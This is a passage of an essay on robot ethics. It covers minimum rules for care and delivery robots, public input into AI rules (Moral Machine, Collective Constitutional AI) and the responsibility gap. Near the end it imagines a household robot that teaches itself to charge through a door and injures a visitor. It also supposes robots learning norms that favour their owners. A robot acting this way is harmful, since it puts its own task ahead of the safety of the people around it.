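Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink* reports a poll about a patient who orders her care robot to fetch alcohol. Some people's answers depended on whether she owned the robot. Deferring to the owner may be a reasonable way to respect a patient's choices at home. In a nursing home, though, the company that runs it owns the robot, so the same rule would let the company decide what residents may have.

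A manufacturer can also hide self-interest in how a robot weighs its duties. The Andersons later expanded their list to seven duties, including a duty to maintain readiness, which covers charging the battery. This duty is sensible because a robot with a flat battery can't help anyone. But if a manufacturer quietly gave the duty more weight, its robot would run down less often and leave residents waiting longer, and few buyers would notice the cause.

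Kuipers would have robots learn from the society around them, as children do. They would start with simple rules for situations that leave no time to think, such as when a child runs into traffic, and improve those rules through experience and people's criticism. A robot that learned this way would handle the headache as the staff of that home do, so if the nurses hand out mild painkillers and tell the doctor afterwards, the robot would too. Kuipers would presumably not give a new robot access to the medicine cabinet, because he thinks robots should earn trust slowly before people give them much power.

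A robot that learns norms from people's reactions can learn norms that favor its owner. Malle explains that children learn how strict a rule is partly by seeing how strongly people react when somebody breaks it. In Seoul, pedestrians mostly stepped aside for delivery robots without a fuss. A robot that learned from them could conclude that people are supposed to make way for it. Robots would likewise learn poorly from nursing-home residents who are too ill to complain.

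Pereira objects that software that learns from experience needs accidents to learn from, when the point is to avoid them. He cites a self-driving car that entered a junction on a yellow light and hit a car turning left. The self-driving car had obeyed the rules but hadn't allowed for other drivers breaking them. He therefore wants preventive rules in place from the start. Learning also makes inspection difficult, because a robot may have learned something different a few months after it passes. Kuipers suggests that people could extend the trust one robot has earned to identical robots, but then a bad lesson could spread through a fleet just as easily.

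Kuipers concludes that no simple, fixed set of rules can guide robots adequately. He is probably right about a complete morality, but a minimum only has to limit what a robot may learn. A nursing-home robot could learn local manners from the staff and still be unable to learn that it may take one resident's pills to give to another.

### Rules for the people around the robot

The EPSRC principles came out of a meeting in September 2010 of experts from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. The group thought Asimov had addressed the wrong party. Robots are tools, it argued, so any law should bind the people who design, sell and use them. Its five principles are roughly these:

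1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
3. Robots are products, and makers should design them to be safe and secure.
4. Makers shouldn't use the illusion of emotions or intentions to exploit vulnerable users.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

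These principles leave open whether the resident gets his tablet, but they direct attention to the people who created the problem. The home chose to run a shift with no doctor on call. It could have named a nurse for the robot to contact, or asked a doctor to approve two ordinary tablets a day for residents whose records show no particular risk. Either step would have largely prevented the dilemma. *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare* likewise leaves responsibility with caregivers, designers and institutions, because robots can't bear it.

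The group also considered whether owners could protect robots from thieves and vandals, such as with built-in electric shocks. It deleted a phrase that would have guaranteed a right to include "self defence" in robots. The deletion goes further than existing law, under which a court would ask whether the owner had committed something like assault without a reasonable excuse. Compliance with a ban on arming robots to protect themselves is unusually easy to check, and the ban stops owners from putting their property ahead of people.

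But a company could comply with all five principles and still let its robots honk as they travel along the pavement, provided no other law forbade it. The group intended the principles to inform debate, not as strict laws. A minimum standard that bound only people would still need at least a few rules about what their robots may do.

Disclosure makes such rules enforceable. Britain registers who is responsible for each car but not who owns each dog, and the EPSRC group thought robots should be treated more like cars. It suggested that a register might cover only robots whose owner isn't obvious, such as those that roam outside a house or work in a school or hospital. People harmed by one of these robots could then find out whom to complain to.

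People also need to know what a robot will do. In his part of the joint reply, Winfield thinks an elderly person should be able to ask her care robot why it just did something and what it would do if she fell. *Should Care Robots Answer?* argues that the priorities designers program into a robot can serve as the moral standards behind its explanations, even if the robot has no convictions of its own. A fluent explanation can still be false, so an inspector needs an event record to check it against.

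In the headache case, the record would show when the resident asked, whom the robot called and how long nobody answered. It would expose a home that had saved money by leaving nobody on call, but it couldn't replace the call itself. In the simulated care home of *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024), the robot can report a missed pill at once, and a care worker elsewhere reviews its records several times a week. That is often enough to notice a pattern of missed pills but far too slow for someone in pain. Keeping records also reduces privacy, and the EPSRC group wanted data kept only for a limited time.

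A law requiring a means of stopping the machine has to define a safe stop for each kind of robot. A robot that goes limp while lifting a resident will drop her, and a car that stops dead on a motorway endangers everyone behind it. The law also has to put the control within reach of the person in danger, since a button in the owner's app is no use to a pedestrian pinned against a wall.

### Cooperation between rival machines

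When robots from competing companies meet, each can gain by making the other wait. In *Designed to Cooperate*, Loke (2021) proposes that separately owned machines in public places should try to cooperate first and consider alternatives only if that causes problems. A delivery robot and a cleaning robot would make way for each other. Robots would go in single file where a pavement narrows, even if this slowed them down, and would warn one another about hazards.

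Loke takes the idea from Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. A robot would pick the action it rates best for all the robots to take, whereas a selfish robot would pick the action that suits it best given what the others are doing.

To show that this can pay, Loke uses a game called the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. With invented numbers in place of Loke's letters, one hunter's rewards are:

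| | The other hunts the stag | The other hunts a rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt the stag** | 3 | 0 |
| **Hunt a rabbit** | 2 | 2 |

Each hunter does best by going for the stag if the other does too, but may doubt that the other will. If the other hunter cooperates with probability *x*, the stag is worth 3*x* on average and the rabbit is worth 2, so the stag is the better choice only if *x* is above two-thirds. A law requiring every robot to cooperate would push *x* close to 1, and companies would then mostly comply out of self-interest. Sharing warnings about hazards may work like this.

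Kant's question would lead both Ana and Ben to want every car to minimise harm, but each would still be safer in one that puts its own passengers first. Loke acknowledges that a cooperative machine may be exploited by a faulty or malicious one. The rule therefore has to be compulsory for conflicts like Ana and Ben's, and officials have to keep checking robots after manufacturers sell them.

Robots that cooperate with one another may still be a nuisance to people. Ten robots in an orderly single file could block a shop doorway for longer than two competing to get past. Loke wants machines to cooperate with humans too, but leaves open whether Kant's question would work in mixed groups. The answer to that question may also differ for a robot carrying lunch and one carrying blood for a transfusion, because delay would have different consequences.

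Cooperation between robots could matter even in the nursing home. Suppose one company's robot gives the resident a painkiller at noon, and he asks another company's robot for more at one o'clock. The second robot can avoid a double dose only if the first shares its record. A manufacturer that wants the home to buy only its robots has a reason not to share that record.

"Be cooperative" is too vague for an inspector to check, and Loke doubts that tests could cover every situation. But he suggests certifying robots with something like a driving test, and having cities publish cooperation rules for robots to download. Specific conventions about passing, queuing and sharing safety information would suit such a test.

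### Should robots be safe rather than moral?

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that nobody has given a good reason to build robots that reason morally. They accept that robots will work in hospitals and other places where moral questions arise. But a therapy dog works in a care home too, and people train it to be safe without expecting it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, is involved in matters of life and death, yet a human operator makes the decision.

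Preventing harm isn't a good enough reason either, they argue. People already make machines safer without making them moral, by putting guards on lawnmowers and sensors on lift doors, and by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. If "moral" only means harmless, "safe" is the more accurate word. Calling a robot moral also encourages users to believe that it cares about them, which may help sales.

Defenders of moral machines reply that complex robots will meet situations no engineer foresaw. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict where such robots work. AlphaGo's designers couldn't predict its next move in the board game Go, but this endangered nobody because the program could only play Go. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also find it inconsistent to call robots unpredictable and then promise that moral reasoning will make the public trust them. People need standards and certification to trust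 the way companies develop robots.

Some researchers hope that a moral robot would refuse to be misused. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that it is often unclear what counts as misuse. They imagine a woman who has been drinking and tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car's breathalyser stops it from starting. A milder example is an old man who asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine.

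They are equally sceptical that robots could reason about morality better than people, since this assumes that someone already knows the right answers to check them against. People who left moral decisions to machines might also lose the skill. They argue that building such robots wouldn't reveal much about human morality either, because it depends on emotion and circumstance as well as theory. They conclude that governments should temporarily ban the sale of robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, while letting academics continue to study them.

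In the painkiller case, their approach would mean locking the dispenser and leaving the decision to a human, which is attractive as long as a human responds.

The best reply comes from the philosopher Fabio Fossa, who co-wrote the joint response. He imagines a robot that safely feeds a patient whose body is failing but whose judgment is sound. She decides to stop eating and die, but the robot keeps feeding her. Many people would consider this seriously wrong, even though the robot never injures her. Fossa also argues that if a job requires moral judgment when a person does it, giving the whole job to a machine includes giving it the moral decisions. A company could program the robot to stop whenever a moral question came up, but customers would find it less useful.

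*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) goes further, claiming that a service robot can't be truly ethical unless it explicitly deliberates about the implications of its actions. Fossa's example shows that a standard limited to injury leaves out something important, but it doesn't support this stronger claim. A simple rule that the robot must stop and call a person when a patient refuses food could fill the gap, and the robot wouldn't need a theory of autonomy to follow it. A human should in any case make the difficult judgment of whether the patient is of sound mind.

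Adam Poulsen, the joint reply's lead author, proposes a similar order of priority, in which the user's freedom matters within limits set by safety. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer, but takes back control if the user is about to hit somebody. Winfield agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that robots with explicit moral reasoning aren't inevitable. But he thought a ban on selling them was premature, because in 2019 only laboratory prototypes existed. That reason is weaker now that some robots run on AI models that check instructions against written rules. If robots with explicit moral reasoning ever became practical, Winfield wanted public consultation first and then stricter oversight than for other robots.

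Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are largely right that the minimum can be built without moral reasoning in the machine. They are less convincing about what it should cover, because "safe" is too narrow to describe rules about whether a patient may refuse food or whether a wheelchair user has to wait for a robot delivering someone's lunch.

### What belongs in the floor

Six elements pass all three tests reasonably well, if legislators write them in terms of things a robot can detect and do.

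| Element | How an outsider can check it | Selfish move it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The robot acts only within written permissions, and otherwise calls a named person | Ask for an unapproved drug and see whom it calls | An owner cuts staff and lets the robot improvise |
| It doesn't push, strike or obstruct people to finish an errand or protect itself | Stage encounters, including with wheelchairs and white canes | An owner saves time at pedestrians' expense |
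| It carries no weapon or shock device for its own defence | Inspect the hardware | An owner puts property ahead of people |
| A person in danger can bring it to a safe stop | Use the control in the middle of a task | A maker or owner keeps the robot working over somebody's objection |
| It records events, and a register names who is responsible for it | Compare the record with a staged event | A maker or owner hides a fault |
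| It follows shared conventions and passes safety information to other makers' robots | Put rival robots in one corridor | A company profits from robots that never give way |

Under these rules, the robot doesn't hand over an unapproved tablet. It tells the resident that it won't and calls the nurse the home has named. If she doesn't answer, it calls the next person on the list, and it calls an ambulance if the resident shows a warning sign that a doctor has specified, such as slurred speech. He may have to put up with his headache for a while, which is a real drawback. A home that finds the delay unacceptable can get a doctor to approve ordinary painkillers in advance.

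People who think residents should have whatever they ask for and people who think doctors should always decide can both accept this arrangement, because neither group has to adopt the other's view as the general rule. They couldn't both accept a fixed weight for autonomy against health, which makes such a weight too contested for a minimum standard. The same is true of any general formula for minimising deaths or total harm. Asimov's First Law and a broad duty to cooperate are too vague for inspectors to check, and norms a robot learns from the people around it may repeat the selfish habits a minimum is supposed to prevent.

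## Who should speak for society?

A rule that robots must not obstruct people needs a distance, a waiting time and a list of exceptions, and each of these choices favours some people over others. A legislature could make them itself or use one of four alternatives. A government can appoint an expert commission to give advice. A technical standards committee, whose members often work for companies, writes requirements that engineers can test. A mass survey collects separate answers from as many people as possible. A deliberative panel, such as a citizens' jury, has a small group hear evidence and argue before deciding.

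These are rough judgments of how they compare:

| Body | Legitimacy | Competence | Speed | Resistance to industry influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | High, since voters can remove its members | Low on technical detail | Slow | Medium: companies lobby, but members vote in public |
| Expert commission | Medium: an elected government appoints it | High on facts, disputed on values | Fast, but it only advises | Depends on who gets a seat |
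| Standards committee | Low | High on testing | Medium to slow | Low: companies supply much of the expertise |
| Mass survey | Medium: many voices, often a skewed sample | Low: people answer quickly | Fast | High, unless a company writes the questions |
| Deliberative panel | Fairly high if a lottery picks its members | Medium, after hearing evidence | Medium | High, unless the sponsor picks the evidence |

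Germany's ethics commission reported the year after it first met, but parliament took another four years to pass the Act.

Experts' moral competence is harder to judge than their technical knowledge. *Machine Ethics*, by Winfield, Michael and colleagues, describes a test in which the Andersons asked five ethicists whether they agreed with a machine's decisions. Agreement ranged from 75% to 100%, depending on the kind of case. The ethicists disagreed most about whether a carer should accept a patient's refusal of treatment, which is also where a robot most needs guidance.

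### When companies help to write the rules

Industry capture happens when companies gain control over the content of a rule that should restrain them, and it can happen without bribery. A large robot maker can pay three engineers to attend every committee meeting for two years, and they will bring test data that nobody else has. A charity for blind pedestrians may only manage to send one volunteer to two meetings.

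A standard written by a committee of makers can look reasonable but require little of them. The rule "Robots shall give way to pedestrians where practicable" lets each maker decide what is practicable. A numerical limit can be just as weak. If every robot on sale already clears a blocked pavement within eight seconds, the committee may well propose a limit of ten, which would require no changes.

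Company representatives dominate some of these bodies, and robot makers are among the main drafters of China's planned ethics standard. But their presence doesn't prove that companies control the standards for their own benefit. Carmakers redesigned their trucks to do less harm to people in ordinary cars, though no law required it. A committee without industry engineers might also write a test that nobody can run.

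The P7000 series is a set of standards from the IEEE, an international engineering body. Winfield and colleagues explain that these standards and their accompanying guidance offer a method for building values into a machine, with separate documents on transparency, privacy and bias. The company still chooses the values, as it does under BS 8611.

*Engineering Moral Machines*, by Fisher, List and colleagues, reports on a 2016 seminar of computer scientists, philosophers and other researchers at Dagstuhl in Germany. It concludes that companies must not design moral machines without critical input from experts and a transparent process of public scrutiny. Companies could still have a place on the committee under this principle. It is probably safest for a legislature to decide who gives way to whom, and for the committee to work out how to test that rule. The committee could still weaken the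 rule by writing an easy test. It should therefore publish its drafts and votes, the blind pedestrians' representative should be paid to attend, and a regulator should be able to reject the test.

### Forty million decisions

The largest attempt to find out what the public wants from self-driving cars was the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories.

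In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, one group of up to five people or pets dies, and if it swerves, another group dies. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. A session had 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other 12 were split evenly among six factors: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The program randomly varied three more factors: whether saving a group required the car to swerve, whether its members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This variation let Awad and colleagues isolate the effect of each factor by averaging over the others.

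The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones, so in a straight choice between the two, about three decisions in four favoured the young. Respondents also tended to spare people who were crossing legally. They had weaker preferences for women over men and for pedestrians over passengers.

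About 490,000 visitors also answered questions about themselves. Their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion slightly changed the strength of some preferences but didn't reverse any of them.

Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped those with similar answers. Three clusters emerged:

- The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe.
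- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for the young was much weaker.
- The Southern cluster includes Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. It favoured the young more strongly, as well as women and fit people, and cared less than the others about putting humans before pets.

Some of these differences correlated with social conditions. Respondents in richer countries with a stronger rule of law were harsher on people who crossed the road illegally. In countries with greater economic inequality, respondents gave more weight to social status.

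The visitors chose to use a website that spread on social media, so they don't represent their countries. Awad and colleagues think they probably resembled the tech-savvy people who might buy a self-driving car early. The results match known cultural differences, which is some evidence that people weren't clicking at random, but this can't show what people who never visited the site would have wanted. The dilemmas also specified exactly who everyone was and who would die, which a real car can't know.

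The preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers is the most relevant to a minimum standard, because this is the choice competition is most likely to distort. The preference was weak, but about the same in all three clusters, which gives mild international support to a rule against putting passengers first.

### Letting the data drive the car

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned the website's data into a system that could choose for a car. As *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out, Awad had said that the original experiment was meant only to describe people's preferences, yet he and two of its other authors also worked on this system. It works in four steps:

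1. Voters choose between pairs of outcomes. The system used 18.3 million choices from 1.3 million people, or about 14 each. It describes each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many girls or elderly men it involves and whether they are passengers.
2. For each voter, the program learns a list of weights, β, one for each of these numbers. Multiplying the numbers by their weights and adding up the results gives an outcome's score. The probability that the voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is Φ(β·*x* − β·*z*), where Φ is a standard curve that turns a difference of 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%.
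3. The program averages everyone's weights.
4. In an emergency, the car scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the highest.

The car can do this instantly because it doesn't have to consult a million separate models. But an average can overrule a majority. Suppose a car can save either two adults or one child. For two voters, the adults score 1 point more than the child, and for a third, the child scores 3 points more than the adults. Two of the three voters would probably save the adults, but the adults' average lead is (1 + 1 − 3)/3 = −0.33, so the car saves the child.

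Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a slower count of votes simulated from the individual models in 3,000 cases. The two picked the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This shows that averaging loses little information, but not that the individual models predicted their voters correctly, and each had only 14 answers to learn from. In a simulation with invented voters, the models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time when each had learned from 30 answers, and 92.4% when each had learned from 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across a million people.

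The system is intended only for cases that the car can't avoid and the law doesn't settle. A legislature could therefore use it for choices that a minimum standard leaves open, but would have to write the standard some other way.

### Why counting votes isn't neutral

Suppose a town council is choosing a rule for delivery robots on narrow pavements. The options are to ban the robots there, to make them always give way, or to let whoever arrives first go first. Three groups of equal size rank these options:

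| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pedestrians | Ban | Give way | First come |
| Regular customers | Give way | First come | Ban |
| Shopkeepers | First come | Ban | Give way |

(The shopkeepers think a robot that keeps reversing outside their doors is worse than no robot.)

Two of the three groups prefer a ban to giving way, two prefer giving way to first come, and two prefer first come to a ban. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, and no option would beat both of the others in head-to-head votes.

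Whoever sets the order of voting can then choose the result. If the council first votes between a ban and giving way, the ban wins but then loses to first come. If it first votes between giving way and first come, the ban wins in the end. If it first votes between first come and the ban, giving way wins in the end.

Averaging scores avoids cycles because one option always has the highest average, or several tie for it. But averaging also counts how strongly people's answers lean, so a voter with extreme views has more influence than a moderate one. This is not neutral, though a council might think it fair.

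The list of options can also change the result. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with the Borda count, in which each voter gives 4 points to the best of five options, 3 to the next, and so on down to 0. Half the voters rank the options *x, u, v, y, w*, and the other half rank them *y, w, x, u, v*. For each pair of voters, *x* gets 4 + 2 = 6 points and *y* gets 1 + 4 = 5, so *x* wins. If the council drops *u* and *v*, which nobody ranked first, *x* gets 2 + 0 = 2 and *y* gets 1 + 2 = 3, so *y* wins. A car that chose this way could hit a different person because it had detected two more escape routes, even if it would take neither. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that their own method avoids this particular fault.

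### When the public wants what the law forbids

Respondents to the Moral Machine survey strongly favoured the young over the old, while German law forbids a car to weigh people's lives by personal characteristics. Awad and colleagues don't think governments must follow the survey, but they warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a car facing such a choice kills a child.

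One defence of the German rule is that people have rights that a majority can't vote away. Respondents to the survey were somewhat more likely to spare executives than homeless people. A car that followed the average opinion in a very unequal country would give even less protection to the people already worst off. If a majority can't authorise that, a large majority for favouring the young doesn't settle whether cars should do so either.

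Age may still be different from status. Everyone who is old was once young, so a rule that favours the young could give each person more protection early in life and less later, whereas most homeless people will never become executives. But people who are already old when the law passes would get less protection without having had the earlier benefit. The car would also have to guess ages from its cameras, and might mistake a short adult for a child. Because such guesses could go badly wrong, a legislature has good reason to leave age out for now, even if it finds the serious argument for favouring the young persuasive.

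Another defence is that the survey's question was the wrong one. Visitors clicked on one of two pictures and didn't have to justify their choice to anyone. A legislature needs rules that people could justify to those who lose by them, and someone who would click to save the executive might be ashamed to explain that choice to the homeless man. People's answers do change with the question. In the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, many approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers but didn't want a law requiring cars to do so.

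Asking for justifications won't resolve every dilemma, because the child and the old woman each have a reasonable complaint against a rule that sacrifices them. But a minimum standard only has to cover the clear cases. Fisher and colleagues report that Kai Spiekermann, a participant in the Dagstuhl seminar, thought it might be implausible to demand a complete moral code from machines when we don't demand one from people.

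Public preferences can still help within such limits. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a scheme for matching kidney donors with patients. It first finds the sets of matches that help the most patients, then breaks ties using weights learned from the choices of 289 online workers. Under a German-style ban, the designers would also have to remove any forbidden characteristics from the weights.

### Asking the public to write the rules

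In experiments about chatbots, two AI companies have asked the public for written rules or for judgments the companies could turn into rules. The same methods could apply to robots, since some now follow similar lists of written rules.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected rules for a chatbot from 1,002 American adults in 2023. They chose participants to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The participants voted on one another's statements on Polis, an online platform, starting with 21 examples such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Each participant had to vote on about 30 statements before adding one. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

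Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and those they considered irrelevant, which left 275. Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' approval rates:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose group A is twice the size of group B. A statement supported by 95% of A and 40% of B has 77% support overall, but multiplying the two groups' rates gives a score of 0.38. A statement supported by 72% of each group has less support overall but scores higher, at 0.52. Multiplying favours agreement between the groups over a large majority in one of them. The lowest score among the included statements was about 0.72, which requires roughly 85% support in each group if both support the statement equally.

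Huang and colleagues turned the winning statements into a constitution and trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's usual constitution. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe them positively instead of refusing to answer. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well it followed its rules, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet studied how closely such models follow individual principles in their constitutions.

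*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process participatory but also "a kind of rule by the majority". The score guards against majority rule only when the minority forms one of the software's groups. In a version for pavement robots, for example, 20 of 1,000 participants might use wheelchairs, and the software might scatter them across both groups. A rule letting robots wait on dropped kerbs, the sloping sections wheelchair users need, could then win 88% support in each group and score 0.77, which would get it into the constitution even if all 20 voted against it.

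OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a different experiment, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

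Researchers and AI models drafted changes to reduce the disagreement, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company updated its guidelines on political content as a result. The reviewers had a reasonable argument for not accepting every change, because participants had judged single conversations, and a permissive answer that seems harmless in one could help somebody manipulate voters on a large scale.

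OpenAI admits that it didn't check the final proposals with the participants, and that a partly automated process may not seem legitimate enough. It was also less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules, which customers can't override. This is a bigger limitation for anyone hoping to copy the method, because those rules are the nearest thing in a chatbot to a minimum standard, and the public had the least influence over them.

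More recently, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as something the company is still investing in. Both experiments show that ordinary people can contribute usable rules quickly. But the companies ran them voluntarily and were not obliged to accept the results. A legislature could use the same methods, publish its reasons for rejecting a proposal, and face voters afterwards.

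### The people nobody asked

All these surveys missed people whom robots affect. The Moral Machine reached people with internet access and some curiosity about driverless cars. OpenAI required its participants to read English. Huang and colleagues excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because earlier trials with such people had produced poor data. That was understandable for a chatbot, but a similar filter would be a mistake for pavement robots, since a person who has never heard of them may still have to step into the road to avoid one.

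Elections also leave out some of the people robots affect. Children can't vote, although a heavy vehicle is especially dangerous to them. Tourists and recent immigrants usually can't either, though they walk on the same pavements as citizens. A nursing-home resident with dementia may be unable to follow a consultation about the robot that washes her.

A panel can deliberately include some of these people or those who speak for them. Noothigattu and colleagues describe such a group at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that had to decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who were much better informed than visitors to a website. Many answered up to 100 questions each, and models built from their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. But such a panel can't claim to speak for everyone,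 and whoever picks its members has a great deal of power.

Some affected people live in other countries. Fisher and colleagues warn that a manufacturer may impose one culture's morality on another by selling the same machine everywhere. The Munich planner's responsibility principle, for example, gives less weight to risks to people who break traffic rules. That might be acceptable in a city with a safe crossing on every corner, but in a town where the nearest crossing is a kilometre away, it would give less protection to almost everyone who walks. The Moral Machine's respondents in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally.

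Countries therefore need some freedom to set their own rules, but a country that imports all its robots may have little power to demand changes. Small countries could bargain together or accept robots that another country has approved, as long as the maker switches on the local rules for crossings and pavements.

### Local manners and enforceable law

Malle has a simpler answer to whose norms a robot should learn: "obviously, the norms of its community". He thinks a robot's narrow job makes this manageable, because a robot in a home for old people doesn't need to know how to behave in a kindergarten. He also mentions the roboticist AJung Moon's work on finding out what particular groups expect of a robot, for example when a delivery robot and a person need the same lift.

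This would work well for the lift. Staff at one hospital may want the robot to wait for the next lift, while staff at another may prefer it to squeeze in. That choice doesn't need a national vote, and the people who work beside the robot know more about it than a legislator does.

Malle's method suits a minimum standard less well, partly because a street has no single community. The customers waiting for lunch, the shopkeepers and the blind pedestrian have different expectations, and the robot will meet some of these people much more often than others. A community may also have bad norms, such as giving way to the rich. The method therefore needs limits from outside the community, including a ban on blocking the lift when a wheelchair user needs it.

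When asked whether an international panel of experts should choose the values for machines, Pereira didn't insist on any particular body, but said "the result needs to be written in law", which national governments and international agreements would enforce. He also wants Portugal to set up a national commission on the ethics of AI and robotics, modelled on its bioethics commission. In his view, the new commission's advice would have to become law to be of much use.

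An excellent rule from a survey or panel achieves little if companies can ignore it. Legal force doesn't make a rule fair, though, since a captured committee's rule can also become law. In the dropped-kerb case, parliament could hear from a panel that included wheelchair users, then forbid robots to block the kerbs. A standards committee could design a test, such as sending a wheelchair towards a waiting robot and timing how long the robot takes to move. A regulator could then take robots that failed off the pavement, and a survey a year later could show whether wheelchair users still had to go round by the road.

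## How should makers, trainers and owners share responsibility?

Some robots that pass every official test will still hurt people, perhaps because of something they learned afterwards. Suppose a family buys a robot to carry laundry and dishes, and teaches it for a year, as the manual encourages. The children show it how to carry a full tray through the kitchen's swing door by pushing the door with its body, without stopping. The robot then discovers by itself that the door hits the tray less often when the robot speeds up first. The family learns to keep clear of the door. One evening a visitor stands behind the door, and the robot knocks her over and breaks her wrist.

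The visitor needs somebody to pay for her treatment, but everyone involved has an excuse. The maker didn't program the robot to charge at doors. The parents followed the manual. The children taught it to push a door at walking pace, which had never hurt anyone.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that in cases like this it can be unjust to hold anybody responsible. He thinks people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. With ordinary machines, the operating manual settles who had that control, because the operator can learn from it what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

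No manual can list what a robot will do after a year of learning. In Matthias's example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. Engineers can't simply find and remove such habits, because a neural network stores what it has learned as numbers instead of a readable list. A robot that learns by trial and error must also make errors, and it will make them around people if it learns in a home. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap", meaning harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

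Matthias seems to require too much foresight before holding a maker responsible. An engineer could have predicted that a robot that benefits from speed would find ways to go faster, and could have limited its speed near doors, even if nobody at the company could have predicted that this robot would charge at this door. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He adds that there may have been no safer lift to sell, but the household robot's maker could have sold a slower robot.

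Matthias also denies that statistics can close the gap. Even if we know that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, we still don't know who is responsible when one doesn't. This is a fair point about blame, but it is a weak argument about compensation. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 robots and expects 1 in 10,000 to injure somebody each year, at an average cost of $50,000. It can't know who the ten victims will be, but it can set aside $500,000 a year, or $5 per robot. Matthias mostly discusses moral responsibility and liability together, yet a law can require the company to pay without a finding that anyone did wrong.

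### Can people blame the robot?

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) argues that people are always responsible for what robots do. (By "slaves" she means servants that people own, and she insists that robots aren't persons.) People design, make, own and operate robots, and they determine a robot's goals at least indirectly, by deciding how it learns. However long the chain of causes, no robot would exist if people hadn't deliberately decided to build it. She would therefore treat a robot like any other tool, with the operator ordinarily at fault for the damage it does unless it malfunctioned because the company made it badly.

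Bryson worries that companies will otherwise use their machines as an excuse. When a train fails to stop at an unstaffed station early on a Sunday, nobody is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi to the airport. The railway saves a salary, but passengers can expect less from it. Interviewed by Weng (2016) in *How do we regulate robo-morality?*, Bryson calls giving AI ethical status a moral hazard because it lets manufacturers and operators escape their responsibilities.

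In the same interview, she assigns responsibility to the manufacturer if a product fails to meet its advertised specification, and to the owner or operator if somebody uses it improperly. Neither case covers the kitchen robot, because it learned from its household as advertised and the family taught it as the manual suggested. Bryson's more basic point still holds, since the company chose to sell a machine that would keep learning and the family chose to use one. Both could fairly bear the cost, but her point doesn't determine how they should divide it.

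We can solve part of the puzzle by separating the things we want from a responsible person. The visitor wants an explanation and compensation, and the neighbours want protection from the same accident. Even if nobody deserves blame, the maker can provide all of this because it has the technical records, the money and the ability to update the robots.

### Dogs, employees and pupils

A dog also learns from its household, and its owner usually has to pay when it bites someone, in some places even if the owner was careful. This seems fair because the owner chose the dog, knows its habits and can put it on a lead. The breeder normally pays nothing. But a robot's maker can often improve the behaviour of all the robots it has sold with an overnight update, which a breeder can't do with dogs. A family with its first robot also lacks the long experience people have of how dogs behave.

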